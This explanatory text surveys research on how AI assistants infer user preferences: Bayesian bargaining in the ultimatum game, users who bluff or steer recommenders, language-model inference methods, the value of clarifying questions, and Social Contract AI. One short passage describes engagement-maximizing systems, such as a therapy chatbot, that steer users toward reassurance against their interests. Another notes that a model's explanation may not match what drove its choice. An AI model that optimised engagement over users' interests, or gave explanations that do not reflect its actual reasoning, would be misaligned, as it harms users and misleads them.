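Now suppose the assistant works for someone else, such as a shop, and bargains with the user. They play ten rounds of the ultimatum game over $10, with the assistant as the proposer. The assistant considers the same three values of α as in the earlier worked example, but it is almost sure that this user cares only about money, so it gives α = 0 a prior of 98 percent and α = 0.5 and α = 1 one percent each. It assumes the user is noisily rational with λ = 1, and in each round it makes the whole-dollar offer that maximizes its own expected earnings from that round.

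| Rejections of $2 so far | Probability that α = 0 | Expected earnings from offering $2 | From offering $3 | From offering $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | $6.93 | $6.60 | $5.88 |
| 1 | 0.87 | $6.27 | $6.23 | $5.84 |
| 2 | 0.48 | $3.84 | $4.79 | $5.66 |

The assistant offers $2 in the first round. If the user rejects it, the assistant offers $2 again, and after another rejection it offers $4. Each time the user accepts $4, the assistant becomes a little more confident that they care only about money, but not enough to lower the offer before the game ends.

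Suppose the assistant's first guess was right and the user cares only about money. Accepting $2 in all ten rounds earns $20. Rejecting twice earns nothing in those two rounds and then $4 in each of the other eight, for a total of $32. The user gains $12 by appearing more averse to inequity than they are.

The bluff costs $4 and then gains $2 per round, so it is profitable in any game of more than four rounds. In a game with no fixed end and a discount factor of γ per round, accepting is worth 2 ÷ (1 − γ) and bluffing is worth 4γ² ÷ (1 − γ). Bluffing is then better only for someone patient enough to have a γ above about 0.71.

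A user who really has an α of 1 would usually also reject $2 and accept $4. The assistant wrongly assumes that each response reflects only how much the user likes that offer, and a longer record of the same game would not correct this error.

The incentive is different when the assistant bargains on the user's behalf. If the same money-loving user convinces their own assistant that α is 1, it will turn down offers of $2 and $3 that the user would have liked to accept. The user does better by telling the assistant the truth and leaving any bluffing to it. The one exception is when the other side can see how the assistant decides. A stubborn assistant may then attract better offers, so the user might gain by making it more stubborn than they are.

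People may also treat an assistant differently from the user it represents. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI, in all five games it tested, including the ultimatum game. Some of these AI partners were acting for a person who had delegated the decision. An assistant that learned how others respond to its user could therefore be wrong about how they will respond to the assistant itself.

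### How far ahead a user must plan

Recommendation systems create a milder conflict of interest, because users want good recommendations and the system's owner wants them to stay longer. A listener may want calm music while working but also like a singer whose songs are distracting. Once one of these songs starts, the listener keeps listening, so the system records a long session and recommends more songs like it.

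Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what such a listener must do to steer the system. In the model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to start listening, and an impulsive part determines for how long. The system tries to maximize listening time and infers the listener's type from their decisions about whether to start.

If enough people want calm music, the system can offer it from the start. Otherwise the listener has to refuse the tempting song when the system offers it. This means getting nothing now in exchange for better recommendations later. With a discount factor of γ per recommendation, refusing is worth it if:

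1 ÷ (1 − γ) > value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the tempting song)

The left side is the listener's effective planning horizon, roughly the number of recommendations ahead they consider. If calm music is worth 10 and the tempting song is worth 5, a horizon of just over 2 is enough. If the song is worth 9, the horizon must exceed 10. Listeners with shorter horizons accept the song every time, so the system steers them.

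A signal that takes a little effort to send can shorten the required horizon. Suppose the system adds a "not interested" button that takes some effort to press. The listener can then play some of the tempting songs while using the button to show what they want. The table assumes that calm music is worth 10, that tempting songs hold the listener twice as long, and that each press of the button subtracts 1.

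| Value of the tempting song | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 6.5 |

The button helps most when the two kinds of music are almost equally good, which is also when bad recommendations harm the listener least.

Shirali applies the same model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that mainly offers reassurance may hold longer conversations than one that helps its user make progress, so a system built to maximize engagement would favor reassurance. The results are purely theoretical and assume that users know how much they value each option and that the system knows the strategy of every type of user. A person who does not realize that the reassurance is unhelpful would not try to steer away from it, however far ahead they plan.

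### Evidence that people adapt

In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), people responded differently in the ultimatum game when they thought an AI was learning from them. In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told about half of them that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected offers of $1 to $3 more often than the control group.

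The result fits the bluffing example, but a second experiment suggests a different motive. Some participants learned that only other people would meet the AI they were training. They rejected low offers about as often as those who expected to meet it themselves, and both groups did so more often than a control group. Personal gain can't explain this, so many participants may have wanted the AI to be fair. The training groups, unlike the control group, also saw a picture of a webcam, and a feeling of being watched may have contributed. The stakes were also low. The bonus was 5 percent of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 risked only 15 cents.

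*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people again changed their behavior to train an AI. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that the change persisted after the reason for it was gone. He also warns that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Whatever the motive, an assistant that estimated α from these responses would get a higher value than the same people show when they are not training an AI.

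The clearest evidence that people try to influence their own recommendations comes from a study of music player users, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657 of them. It distinguishes naive users, who respond to each song in whatever way is most enjoyable at the time, from strategic users, who also consider how their response will affect later recommendations. Naive users' behavior should therefore not depend on what they believe about the algorithm.

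To test this, the researchers varied what participants believed. They told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave the rest no such information. The player actually chose every song in both sessions at random, whatever participants had been told.

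Participants gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes if they thought these mattered most, and 6.4 if they thought listening time mattered most. Compared with participants who did not expect personal recommendations, those who did gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked on the player's other controls about seven more times.

Participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted might explain some of the results, but not all of them. The instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, yet they reduced the number of likes and dislikes by three compared with giving no information. Nobody told participants that the researchers were counting clicks on the other controls, either.

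One result fits the strategic model less well. People who expect personal recommendations have more reason to care how the algorithm works, so information about it should affect them more. The researchers found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that participants relied on their existing beliefs about music services, where likes seem to matter most.

Extra likes also aren't necessarily misleading, and most of the changes in the experiment look like an effort to give the algorithm more information. The survey afterward provides better evidence of concealment. Nearly half of the participants said that they try to influence algorithms in everyday life, and some ignore things they like so that they won't see too many of them. A naive user model would treat the things these people skip as things they dislike.

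### What a strategic user model adds and costs

A strategic user model includes what the user believes about the assistant and how much they care about its future behavior. With such a model, an assistant can recognize that a user may skip a song they enjoy to avoid being recommended more like it, or reject an offer to get a better one. It can also predict that people will behave differently when the assistant changes. If listeners press "like" because they believe likes affect their recommendations, a platform that announces it will use listening time instead will get fewer likes, even from people whose tastes have not changed.

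Users' beliefs about how an assistant learns add another difficulty because they are also hidden and vary from person to person. Treiman and colleagues never told participants how the AI would learn from their choices, so each person had to guess. To interpret a rejection correctly, an assistant would have to guess what that user believed.

The assistant's conclusions can depend heavily on that guess. In the bargaining example, suppose the assistant believes that one in ten users who care only about money will bluff by rejecting the first two offers. After two rejections, it gives α = 0 a probability of 88 percent, compared with 48 percent before. It therefore offers $2 again in the third round, so the bluff fails.

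But an honest refusal no longer raises the offer either. A user with an α of 1 gets the same $2 offer, which is worth −4 to them, and will almost certainly reject it again. Both sides then get nothing from a $10 round that they could have shared if the assistant had offered $4. The assistant's suspicion protects it from users who exaggerate their dislike of unequal splits, but it harms users who really feel that dislike.

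How many users bluff also depends on how the assistant responds to rejections. If two rejections no longer raise the offer, users who care only about money have no reason to reject twice. Some will stop bluffing, which makes rejections informative again, and others may bluff for longer. An estimate based on last year's users may therefore be wrong once the assistant starts acting on it.

When the user and the assistant share interests, Milli and Dragan suggest making the assistant easier to teach instead of giving it a more elaborate model of how people teach. Users can understand a literal assistant more easily, and Milli and Dragan prove that it loses nothing if the user is a good teacher rather than a literal one. This advice does not apply to an assistant that bargains against its user, because the user can exploit the assistant more easily when its reaction to a rejection is easier to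 predict.

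## How language models infer preferences, and when they should ask

The methods described so far need someone to list the possible preferences in advance, as with the three values of α. That works for splitting $10, but nobody could list everything a person might want from a holiday or a computer program. A large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can describe preferences in ordinary language and has learned a lot about what people tend to want. Researchers use language models to infer preferences in four main ways.

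| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The user's past choices, as text | A recommendation | The model may learn little from further choices |
| Written hypotheses | A conversation or past choices | Sentences saying what the user wants | The true preference may be missing from the list |
| Language model plus Bayes' rule | The user's situation and actions | A probability for each hypothesis | The model's estimates may be wrong, and it has to make many of them |
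| Training on Bayesian examples | Records of a Bayesian assistant at work | A model that learns more from choices in its prompt | Someone must first build a Bayesian assistant for a similar task |

### Past choices in the prompt

The simplest method is to put the user's past choices in the prompt, the text the model responds to, and ask the model to predict the user's next choice. Any inference about the user's preferences happens inside the network, and the output doesn't describe those preferences.

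*Everything Is Prediction* explains why language models can infer preferences from behavior. A model is trained on text from many kinds of sources, so to predict the next word well, it has to work out which kind it is reading. If the text shows a user choosing cheap flights, the model gives another cheap flight a higher probability, much as Bayes' rule would. However, changing the order of the examples can change the model's predictions, while the posterior from Bayes' rule would stay the same.

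Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well models learn a user's preferences from choices in their prompt. They simulated 624 users with different preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights. They compared the models with the Bayesian Assistant, a program that initially treated all 624 users as equally likely and then applied Bayes' rule exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations, where guessing would score 33.

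| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Neither 30 rounds of choices nor instructions to reason step by step produced a meaningful improvement. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

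A simple rule can look like good inference when most users fit it. Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people as users, and the untrained models predicted their choices well after a single round but did not improve with further rounds. The models probably did well because many people want cheap flights, so they would keep mispredicting the choices of anyone who doesn't.

### Hypotheses in words

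A language model can also write down what it has inferred, for example that a user "prefers direct flights but won't pay more than $50 extra for one". It can revise the sentence after each new choice the user makes, as Social Contract AI does in the ultimatum game. The user can also read the sentence and correct it.

Recommendations can also improve when they are calculated from the model's stated beliefs about the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask the model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and then calculated which flight best fitted the answers. This generally worked better than asking the model for a recommendation directly, so the models had picked up information about users that their recommendations did not reflect.

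Users' goals may change during a conversation. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for twelve, then rule out dairy, then name a favorite brand. A standard assistance game can't represent this because it assumes fixed preferences from a known set. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the open-universe assistance game, in which the user's set of goals can grow, shrink or change. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied.

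Their method, called GOOD, writes these goals in ordinary language and updates them in three steps:

1. A language model proposes sets of goals, including some that the user has not stated but the conversation suggests.
2. It compares pairs of sets and judges which one fits the conversation better.
3. It drops sets that keep losing and uses the strongest ones to choose an action or decide what to talk about next.

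GOOD relies on a language model's judgment of what the user probably wants, given what they have said, rather than on a formula linking goals to behavior. Each set of goals starts with one win and one loss, and a clear victory in a comparison adds two wins. GOOD acts on a set once wins make up at least 85 percent of its record over enough comparisons. Three straight clear victories are enough, because they bring the record to seven wins and one loss, or 87.5 percent. This figure is not the probability that the user has those goals, and a poor set can score highly if its rivals are worse.

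Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of 20 candidates included the correct answer, comparing candidates in pairs identified it every time, while asking a model to pick the most likely candidate or give each one a probability succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When the model had to write its own candidates, comparing pairs succeeded only 33 percent of the time, slightly less often than answering the question directly. Better ranking therefore helped only when the correct answer was on the list.

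They also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robot and programming tasks. Language models played the users, such as Zoe, who is allergic to nuts and loves lemon drizzle cake. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the full conversation or a summary of it, though it cost more per round. This evidence is fairly weak because the researchers tried seven versions of GOOD but only one of each alternative.

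### Language models combined with Bayes' rule

A language model may be good at judging what a person would do in a given situation but bad at combining many such judgments. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) therefore leave the combining to an ordinary program. In their method, LAIP, a language model lists hypotheses about what a person wants and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. The program then uses these estimates as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

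In one test, a person looking for lunch can see an open Chinese restaurant from the first room. They walk through a second room to a third, see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and go back to eat at the Chinese one. A Mexican restaurant is also open. The route suggests that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The researchers gave GPT-4o 20 hypotheses, so an even split would give each a probability of 5 percent.

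| Method | Probability given to Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican |
|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% |
| One prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 11.9% |
| One prompt asking for the probabilities | 1.2% |

If the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, LAIP gave the same hypothesis a probability of only 0.3 percent. In both cases, two other popular prompting methods raised the probability they assigned to the person preferring Chinese food, which the person ended up eating.

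Gelpí and colleagues repeated the test with ten routes and seven language models. LAIP's conclusions correlated with those of an exact Bayesian calculation for all seven models. When the language model did the final calculation itself, the correlation held for only three, all among the stronger models. Much of the benefit for weaker models therefore came from having a program do the arithmetic.

LAIP can also give less weight to choices that reveal little about a person's preferences. In another test, a simulated coworker named Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but in three of four scenes she eats something else because of illness or a lack of options. LAIP assigned a combined probability of 37 percent to her two true preferences. A direct prompt assigned 5 percent to them and 62 percent to a preference for plain or comfort food.

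The calculation can only be as good as the model's estimates. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which would then enter the Bayesian calculation as serious possibilities. The method also requires a lot of computation because it evaluates every hypothesis separately at every step.

A language model can instead supply the prior, which *Agentic-Priors* (2026) then updates with the user's choices. On four datasets, prompting a model with the choices fell further behind this method as more choices came in, by up to 17 percentage points. On the others, accuracy rose about as fast with prompting but started lower. The method's advantage over a prior with no information shrank quickly, sometimes after a single choice. Statistical models that learned their prior from many other people's choices did better than this method.

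*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a method that also learns from other people. One version sorts them into types, then updates the probability that a new user belongs to each type as the user answers questions. This works best if people do fall into types. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs during conversations, cautions that real users' preferences may be mixed and may change as they talk.

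### Training a model to imitate Bayes' rule

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on the flight task in two ways. In oracle teaching, the examples showed an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In Bayesian teaching, the examples showed the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations in the final round for Gemma 2 9B.

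| Task | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Web shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |

The other two models showed the same ordering on all three tasks. None of the models had seen the hotel or shopping tasks during this training. The shopping result is the most useful, because real products have so many features that an exact Bayesian assistant is difficult to build for them.

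The Bayesian Assistant makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than one that is always right. Its guesses depend only on what it has seen so far, so a model can learn to reproduce them. A teacher that is always right gives first-round answers that depend on preferences the user has not yet revealed, so a model cannot learn how to work them out.

With the 500 human users, models trained by Bayesian teaching improved over the rounds and beat those trained by oracle teaching, but they beat the untrained models in only some model families. They also beat the Bayesian Assistant, even though they had learned from it. This is probably because the Bayesian Assistant assumed users always choose the flight they like best, but people's choices did not always match their stated preferences.

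Good recommendations do not show whether a trained model forms beliefs about its user or has learned a shortcut. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of the fine-tuned Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained by Bayesian teaching agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for oracle teaching. The researchers could also infer the user's likely preferences more accurately from its internal activity.

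They then changed that activity to insert a different belief about the user, and the model's recommendations partly shifted to match it. When they copied beliefs from the Bayesian-taught model into the oracle-taught one, the oracle-taught model improved but still performed worse than the Bayesian-taught model. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to improve both the beliefs and the way the model uses them. The evidence is incomplete, because no single part of the network accounted for the effect.

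### Choosing what to ask

An assistant can often learn a user's preferences faster by asking questions, such as simple comparisons, than by waiting for the user to make choices. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) introduces UserAlign, which generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images and finds the user's favorite by asking them to choose between two at a time.

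UserAlign describes each item with a list of numbers and assumes that the user gives each number a fixed weight. Suppose dish A scores 0.8 for spiciness and −0.5 for plant-based protein, while dish B scores −0.2 and 0.5. Choosing A means that:

0.8 × spice weight − 0.5 × plant weight ≥ −0.2 × spice weight + 0.5 × plant weight

This simplifies to a spice weight at least as large as the plant weight. UserAlign discards every combination of weights that breaks this rule. It then compares its current best item with the item that could beat it by the most under the remaining weights. It stops when no item could beat the current best by more than a set amount.

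Discarding possibilities this way assumes every answer is free of error. The researchers also tried a version that allows for mistakes and has a mathematical guarantee, but it needed many more comparisons. If a user's answers contradict each other so much that no weights fit them all, UserAlign uses the weights that fit best. A mistaken click that causes no contradiction can still rule out the user's true preferences without anyone noticing.

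Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign with 960 people. Some played a character described to them, and others followed their own tastes. The table shows how often participants preferred the final choice to the model's default answer. The alternative method showed random pairs.

| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, playing a character | 10 | 89.2% | 78.3% |
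| Food advice, own tastes | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images, playing a character | 20 | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Images, own tastes | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

UserAlign did better in all four cases, but when people judged images by their own tastes, the difference was well within the margin of error. An assistant's users would normally follow their own tastes, so the results with characters probably overstate the benefit.

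### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up the user's time, so an assistant should ask only if the answer is likely to improve what it does enough to justify that time. The expected improvement is called the value of information.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the user wants the cheap flight and a 30 percent chance that they want the direct one. The right ticket is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 2. If the assistant buys the cheap ticket now, the expected value is:

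0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

With a perfect answer, the assistant would always buy the right ticket, worth 10. The answer is therefore worth 2.4, and the assistant should ask if the question inconveniences the user by less than that. If the assistant were already 95 percent sure which ticket was right, buying now would be worth 9.6 and the answer only 0.4.

Answers are not always reliable, because a user may misread the question or reply without thinking. The table shows what happens if the assistant follows an answer that is correct only some of the time.

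| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected value after asking | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 7.6 | 0 |

An answer that is correct 70 percent of the time is worth nothing here, because the assistant can do equally well by ignoring it and buying the cheap ticket. Any answer that would not change what the assistant does is also worth nothing. For example, if the airline assigns the seats, the assistant has no reason to ask whether its user prefers a window or an aisle, even if it has no idea.

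The choice also depends on whether the user can correct a mistake. Suppose asking a question reduces the value of the outcome by 1 and correcting a mistake reduces it by 2. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the user can fix a wrong booking, buying the cheap ticket immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4, so the assistant should go ahead. If the ticket is non-refundable, buying immediately is worth only 7.6, so the assistant should ask.

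### Estimating the value of a question in conversation

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied this calculation to ordinary conversation. Its method, REVOIR, represents the user's goal as a short list of hypotheses, usually five, written in words. A language model scores how well each hypothesis fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

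Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. They could mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. Say REVOIR gives these hypotheses weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It then takes three steps:

1. It drafts an answer and scores it under each hypothesis. If naming only Gwenn scores 1 for the first film and 0 for the second, answering now has an expected score of 0.6.
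2. It drafts a question, such as "Which version do you mean?", and has a language model play the user under each hypothesis. After each simulated reply, it updates the weights and drafts a new answer. If both replies settle the matter, the expected score is 1.
3. It asks if the gain of 0.4 exceeds the cost of the question and the reply.

REVOIR's user model is a language model that plays the user. The penalty depends on how much the user has to read and write. It is zero for messages within a word limit and grows the further a message exceeds that limit. If the user can correct an answer, REVOIR also simulates the corrections and adds their value to the value of answering now.

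Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the burden of asking, a question can never lower the expected result if the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best action from the same options before and after the answer. This is because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. A real language model may draft a worse answer after asking, so they also prove that asking still helps if the expected benefit is larger than the possible loss from poor drafts.

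REVOIR was tested on 2,000 ambiguous questions. Language models played the users and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first two methods had the same word limits. "Clarifications" counts both questions and corrections.

| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Clarifications, if the user can correct it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
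| REVOIR | 4.4 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 0.57 |
| Asks whatever reduces uncertainty most | 6.9 | 0.52 | 8.1 | 0.57 |
| Asks until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Language model decides for itself whether to ask | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

REVOIR's main advantage here was that it needed less from the user when corrections were possible. Its answers were hardly better than those of a language model that decided for itself whether to ask questions. REVOIR's lead in answer quality was clearer with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. When left to decide for itself at a medium or high reasoning setting, that model asked very few questions and gave worse answers as a result.

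An assistant can also cover every likely meaning in one answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did this with the Santa question by listing the actors in several versions of the film. Its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalize length. Covering several meanings suits factual questions, but not tasks like buying a plane ticket, where the assistant has to choose one option.

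Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included descriptions of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR.

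Real users may not behave like the simulated ones. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated users gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time. People also read some of the conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it had rejected. The simulated users were therefore harder to please, which may make clarification look more useful than it would be for real people.

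REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only together with a follow-up. For example, knowing whether a trip is for work may not change which flight the assistant would buy, but it could lead to a second question about when the meeting starts. Looking further ahead would catch such cases, but each extra step multiplies the number of conversations REVOIR has to simulate.

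## The ultimatum-game test with a language-model assistant

In *Social Contract AI* (2023), Fränken, Kwok and colleagues tested whether an assistant could write down what its users want and then act on what it wrote. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share to a second player, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Language models played both the users and the assistant. The researchers wrote the users' instructions, so they knew what the assistant was supposed to learn. They presented the study at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and call it a proof of concept.

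### How the method works

Constitutional AI relies on principles that people write in advance. Fränken and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict how well such a principle will work when a request is ambiguous or unlike anything in the assistant's training. A constitution may also carry its writers' biases. Social Contract AI keeps only one fixed instruction, which the researchers call the meta-principle: find out the users' norms or preferences, and make the assistant's behavior fit them.

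The system divides the work between two language models, a writer and an actor:

1. Each simulated user gets a hidden one-line instruction, such as "be selfish when making offers", and the users play the ultimatum game with one another.
2. The actor joins some of the games and follows a written policy. Its first policy is random.
3. The writer reads the records of all the games, together with the actor's current policy. If the actor behaved differently from the users, the writer revises the policy.
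4. New copies of the actor play the next round under the revised policy.

The actor never sees the game records or the meta-principle, so everything the system has learned must be in the written policy. The writer was prompted for a short, general principle that did not mention the game, the amounts, the currency or making offers. One such policy was "Always prioritize the well-being of others over your own." A policy like this could in principle guide an assistant in situations unrelated to splitting money.

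### The link to Bayesian inference

Fränken and colleagues describe the writer's task as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the hidden reward function captures the users' norm about how to make and answer offers. They also connect the loop to posterior sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, then updates the probabilities and picks again. In the earlier worked example, the posteriors for α = 0, 0.5 and 1 were 0.12, 0.59 and 0.29. A posterior-sampling assistant would pick one of these values with those probabilities and act on it, rather than on their average. The researchers interpret each policy from the writer as one such pick.

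The sampling is a way of thinking about the system, and the researchers call it "implicit" because the system never calculates a posterior. The writer has no list of candidate utility functions and no stated user model. The researchers also ran the language model at temperature 0, so it always chose the most probable next word. Given the same records, the writer would produce nearly the same policy each time, while real samples would differ.

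### The simulations and their results

GPT-4-0314, a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, played every part. The researchers ran 20 simulations of each setting, with five rounds per simulation. Each round had eight games between users and two between a user and the assistant, which proposed in one and responded in the other. The currency and the amount varied at random between simulations unless a test required otherwise. The main measure was the share that each proposer offered.

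| Users | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|
| All selfish or all altruistic | Offers close to the users' after one revision |
| 80 percent selfish, 20 percent altruistic | A selfish policy in about 80 percent of simulations and an altruistic one in about 20 percent |
| Selfish with dollars, then a test with grams of medicine | Selfish offers of dollars, but much more generous offers of medicine |
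| Altruistic but rude | Slower learning, with offers still short of the users' after five rounds |
| Selfish but flattering | Similarly slow learning |

Selfish users offered 0 percent and altruistic users offered 100 percent, though some printed examples are slightly less extreme, such as a user who kept 1 of 52 apples. The researchers also tried a version in which the assistant mostly played against copies of itself. It learned more slowly in that version because fewer games contained information about the users.

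### Why the match was easy to achieve

The assistant matched the users quickly, but their behavior was unusually easy to interpret. At temperature 0, users with the same instruction made the same offers, so one offer was enough to tell a selfish user from an altruistic one. The earlier worked example was harder because the responder could make mistakes and the candidate values of α were close together. Fränken and colleagues removed this noise so that it wouldn't obscure what the assistant could learn, and they planned to add it later.

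The users, the writer and the actor were also all GPT-4. The users turned the word "selfish" into offers, the writer turned those offers back into a sentence, and the actor acted on the sentence. All three steps relied on GPT-4's interpretation of selfish behavior, which a group of people might not share.

The writer's prompt also included a hint that the users "share some principle", though they might not all have the same one. Another instruction was not to be afraid to push the actor "TO THE EXTREME", which was good advice when the users offered nothing or everything. A group that always offered 30 percent would have been a harder test. The researchers did include a fair policy, but GPT-4 tends to make fair offers unless prompted otherwise, so the assistant's offers were already close to fair before it had learned anything.

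A hint that a norm exists can make language models much better at following it. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) gave language models a group chat whose members followed an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy, and had the models write the next message. Telling them that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant raised their average accuracy from 33.2 to 46.1 percent.

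The effect varied widely between models. Claude Fable 5 rose from 47.4 to 81.6 percent, GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 fell by 10.5 points. The figures are rough because the test has only 38 scenarios, but they suggest that some models can work out a group's norm and don't use it unless someone prompts them to look, which may not happen outside a simulation.

### Groups that disagree

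In mixed groups, each simulation produced a single policy for the whole group. The proportion of selfish policies across simulations matched the proportion of selfish users. As a result, when four out of five users wanted to keep everything, the assistant still learned to give everything away in about one simulation in five. Fränken and colleagues suggest having the assistant learn several policies within one simulation.

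The proportions also fit poorly with posterior sampling, at least if the assistant is looking for one shared norm. Suppose it sees six selfish offers and two altruistic ones, and assumes that all users share a policy but depart from it one time in ten. Each selfish offer multiplies the odds of a selfish norm by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and each altruistic offer divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, the result is:

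9⁶ ÷ 9² = 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1

An assistant that sampled from this posterior would write a selfish policy almost every time, rather than in the observed 80 percent of simulations. Copying one user chosen at random would produce the observed proportions. But with only 20 simulations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent, so the match to the group's composition may also be less close than it appears.

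### Dollars and medicine

In the medicine test, the assistant learned from selfish users who divided dollars, and then it had to divide grams of medicine. Nothing else in its prompt changed. Its offers moved strongly toward altruism, the starting tendency (or "prior") that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen for it.

This counted as an error in the experiment, because the users were instructed to make selfish offers whatever they were dividing. But the assistant had only seen them divide money, and many people who would keep $10 for themselves would share medicine with someone who needed it. The dollar games contained no evidence about whether these users would do the same.

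In a separate exploratory run, the researchers asked the assistant to explain its offers. The assistant, which had learned to put its own interests first, offered 8 of 48 dollars but 22 of 33 liters of baby formula, explaining that formula matters for infants' well-being. A language model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice, even if it sounds sensibly cautious, as this one does.

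Two details suggest that the assistant was not being cautious. First, Fränken and colleagues found similar effects when they trained the assistant on amounts below 1,000 and tested it on amounts in the billions, even though a larger sum of money does not raise the same moral question as medicine. Second, the assistant moved toward a tendency that the researchers had picked arbitrarily, whereas a cautious assistant would ask the user or rely on what people in general want.

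Reversing the test would help separate the explanations. An assistant with a selfish prior could learn from altruistic users who divided dollars, then be asked to divide medicine. It would keep the medicine if it fell back on its prior, but share it if it acted out of concern for the other player.

### Contradictory manners

The rude altruists gave everything away while insulting the other player. One offered all 16 dollars and called the responder an "ungrateful swine". The flattering selfish users kept 31 of 32 dollars and hoped the responder would find the offer to be in their best interest. Because the researchers scored only the offers, the assistant should have ignored the users' manners.

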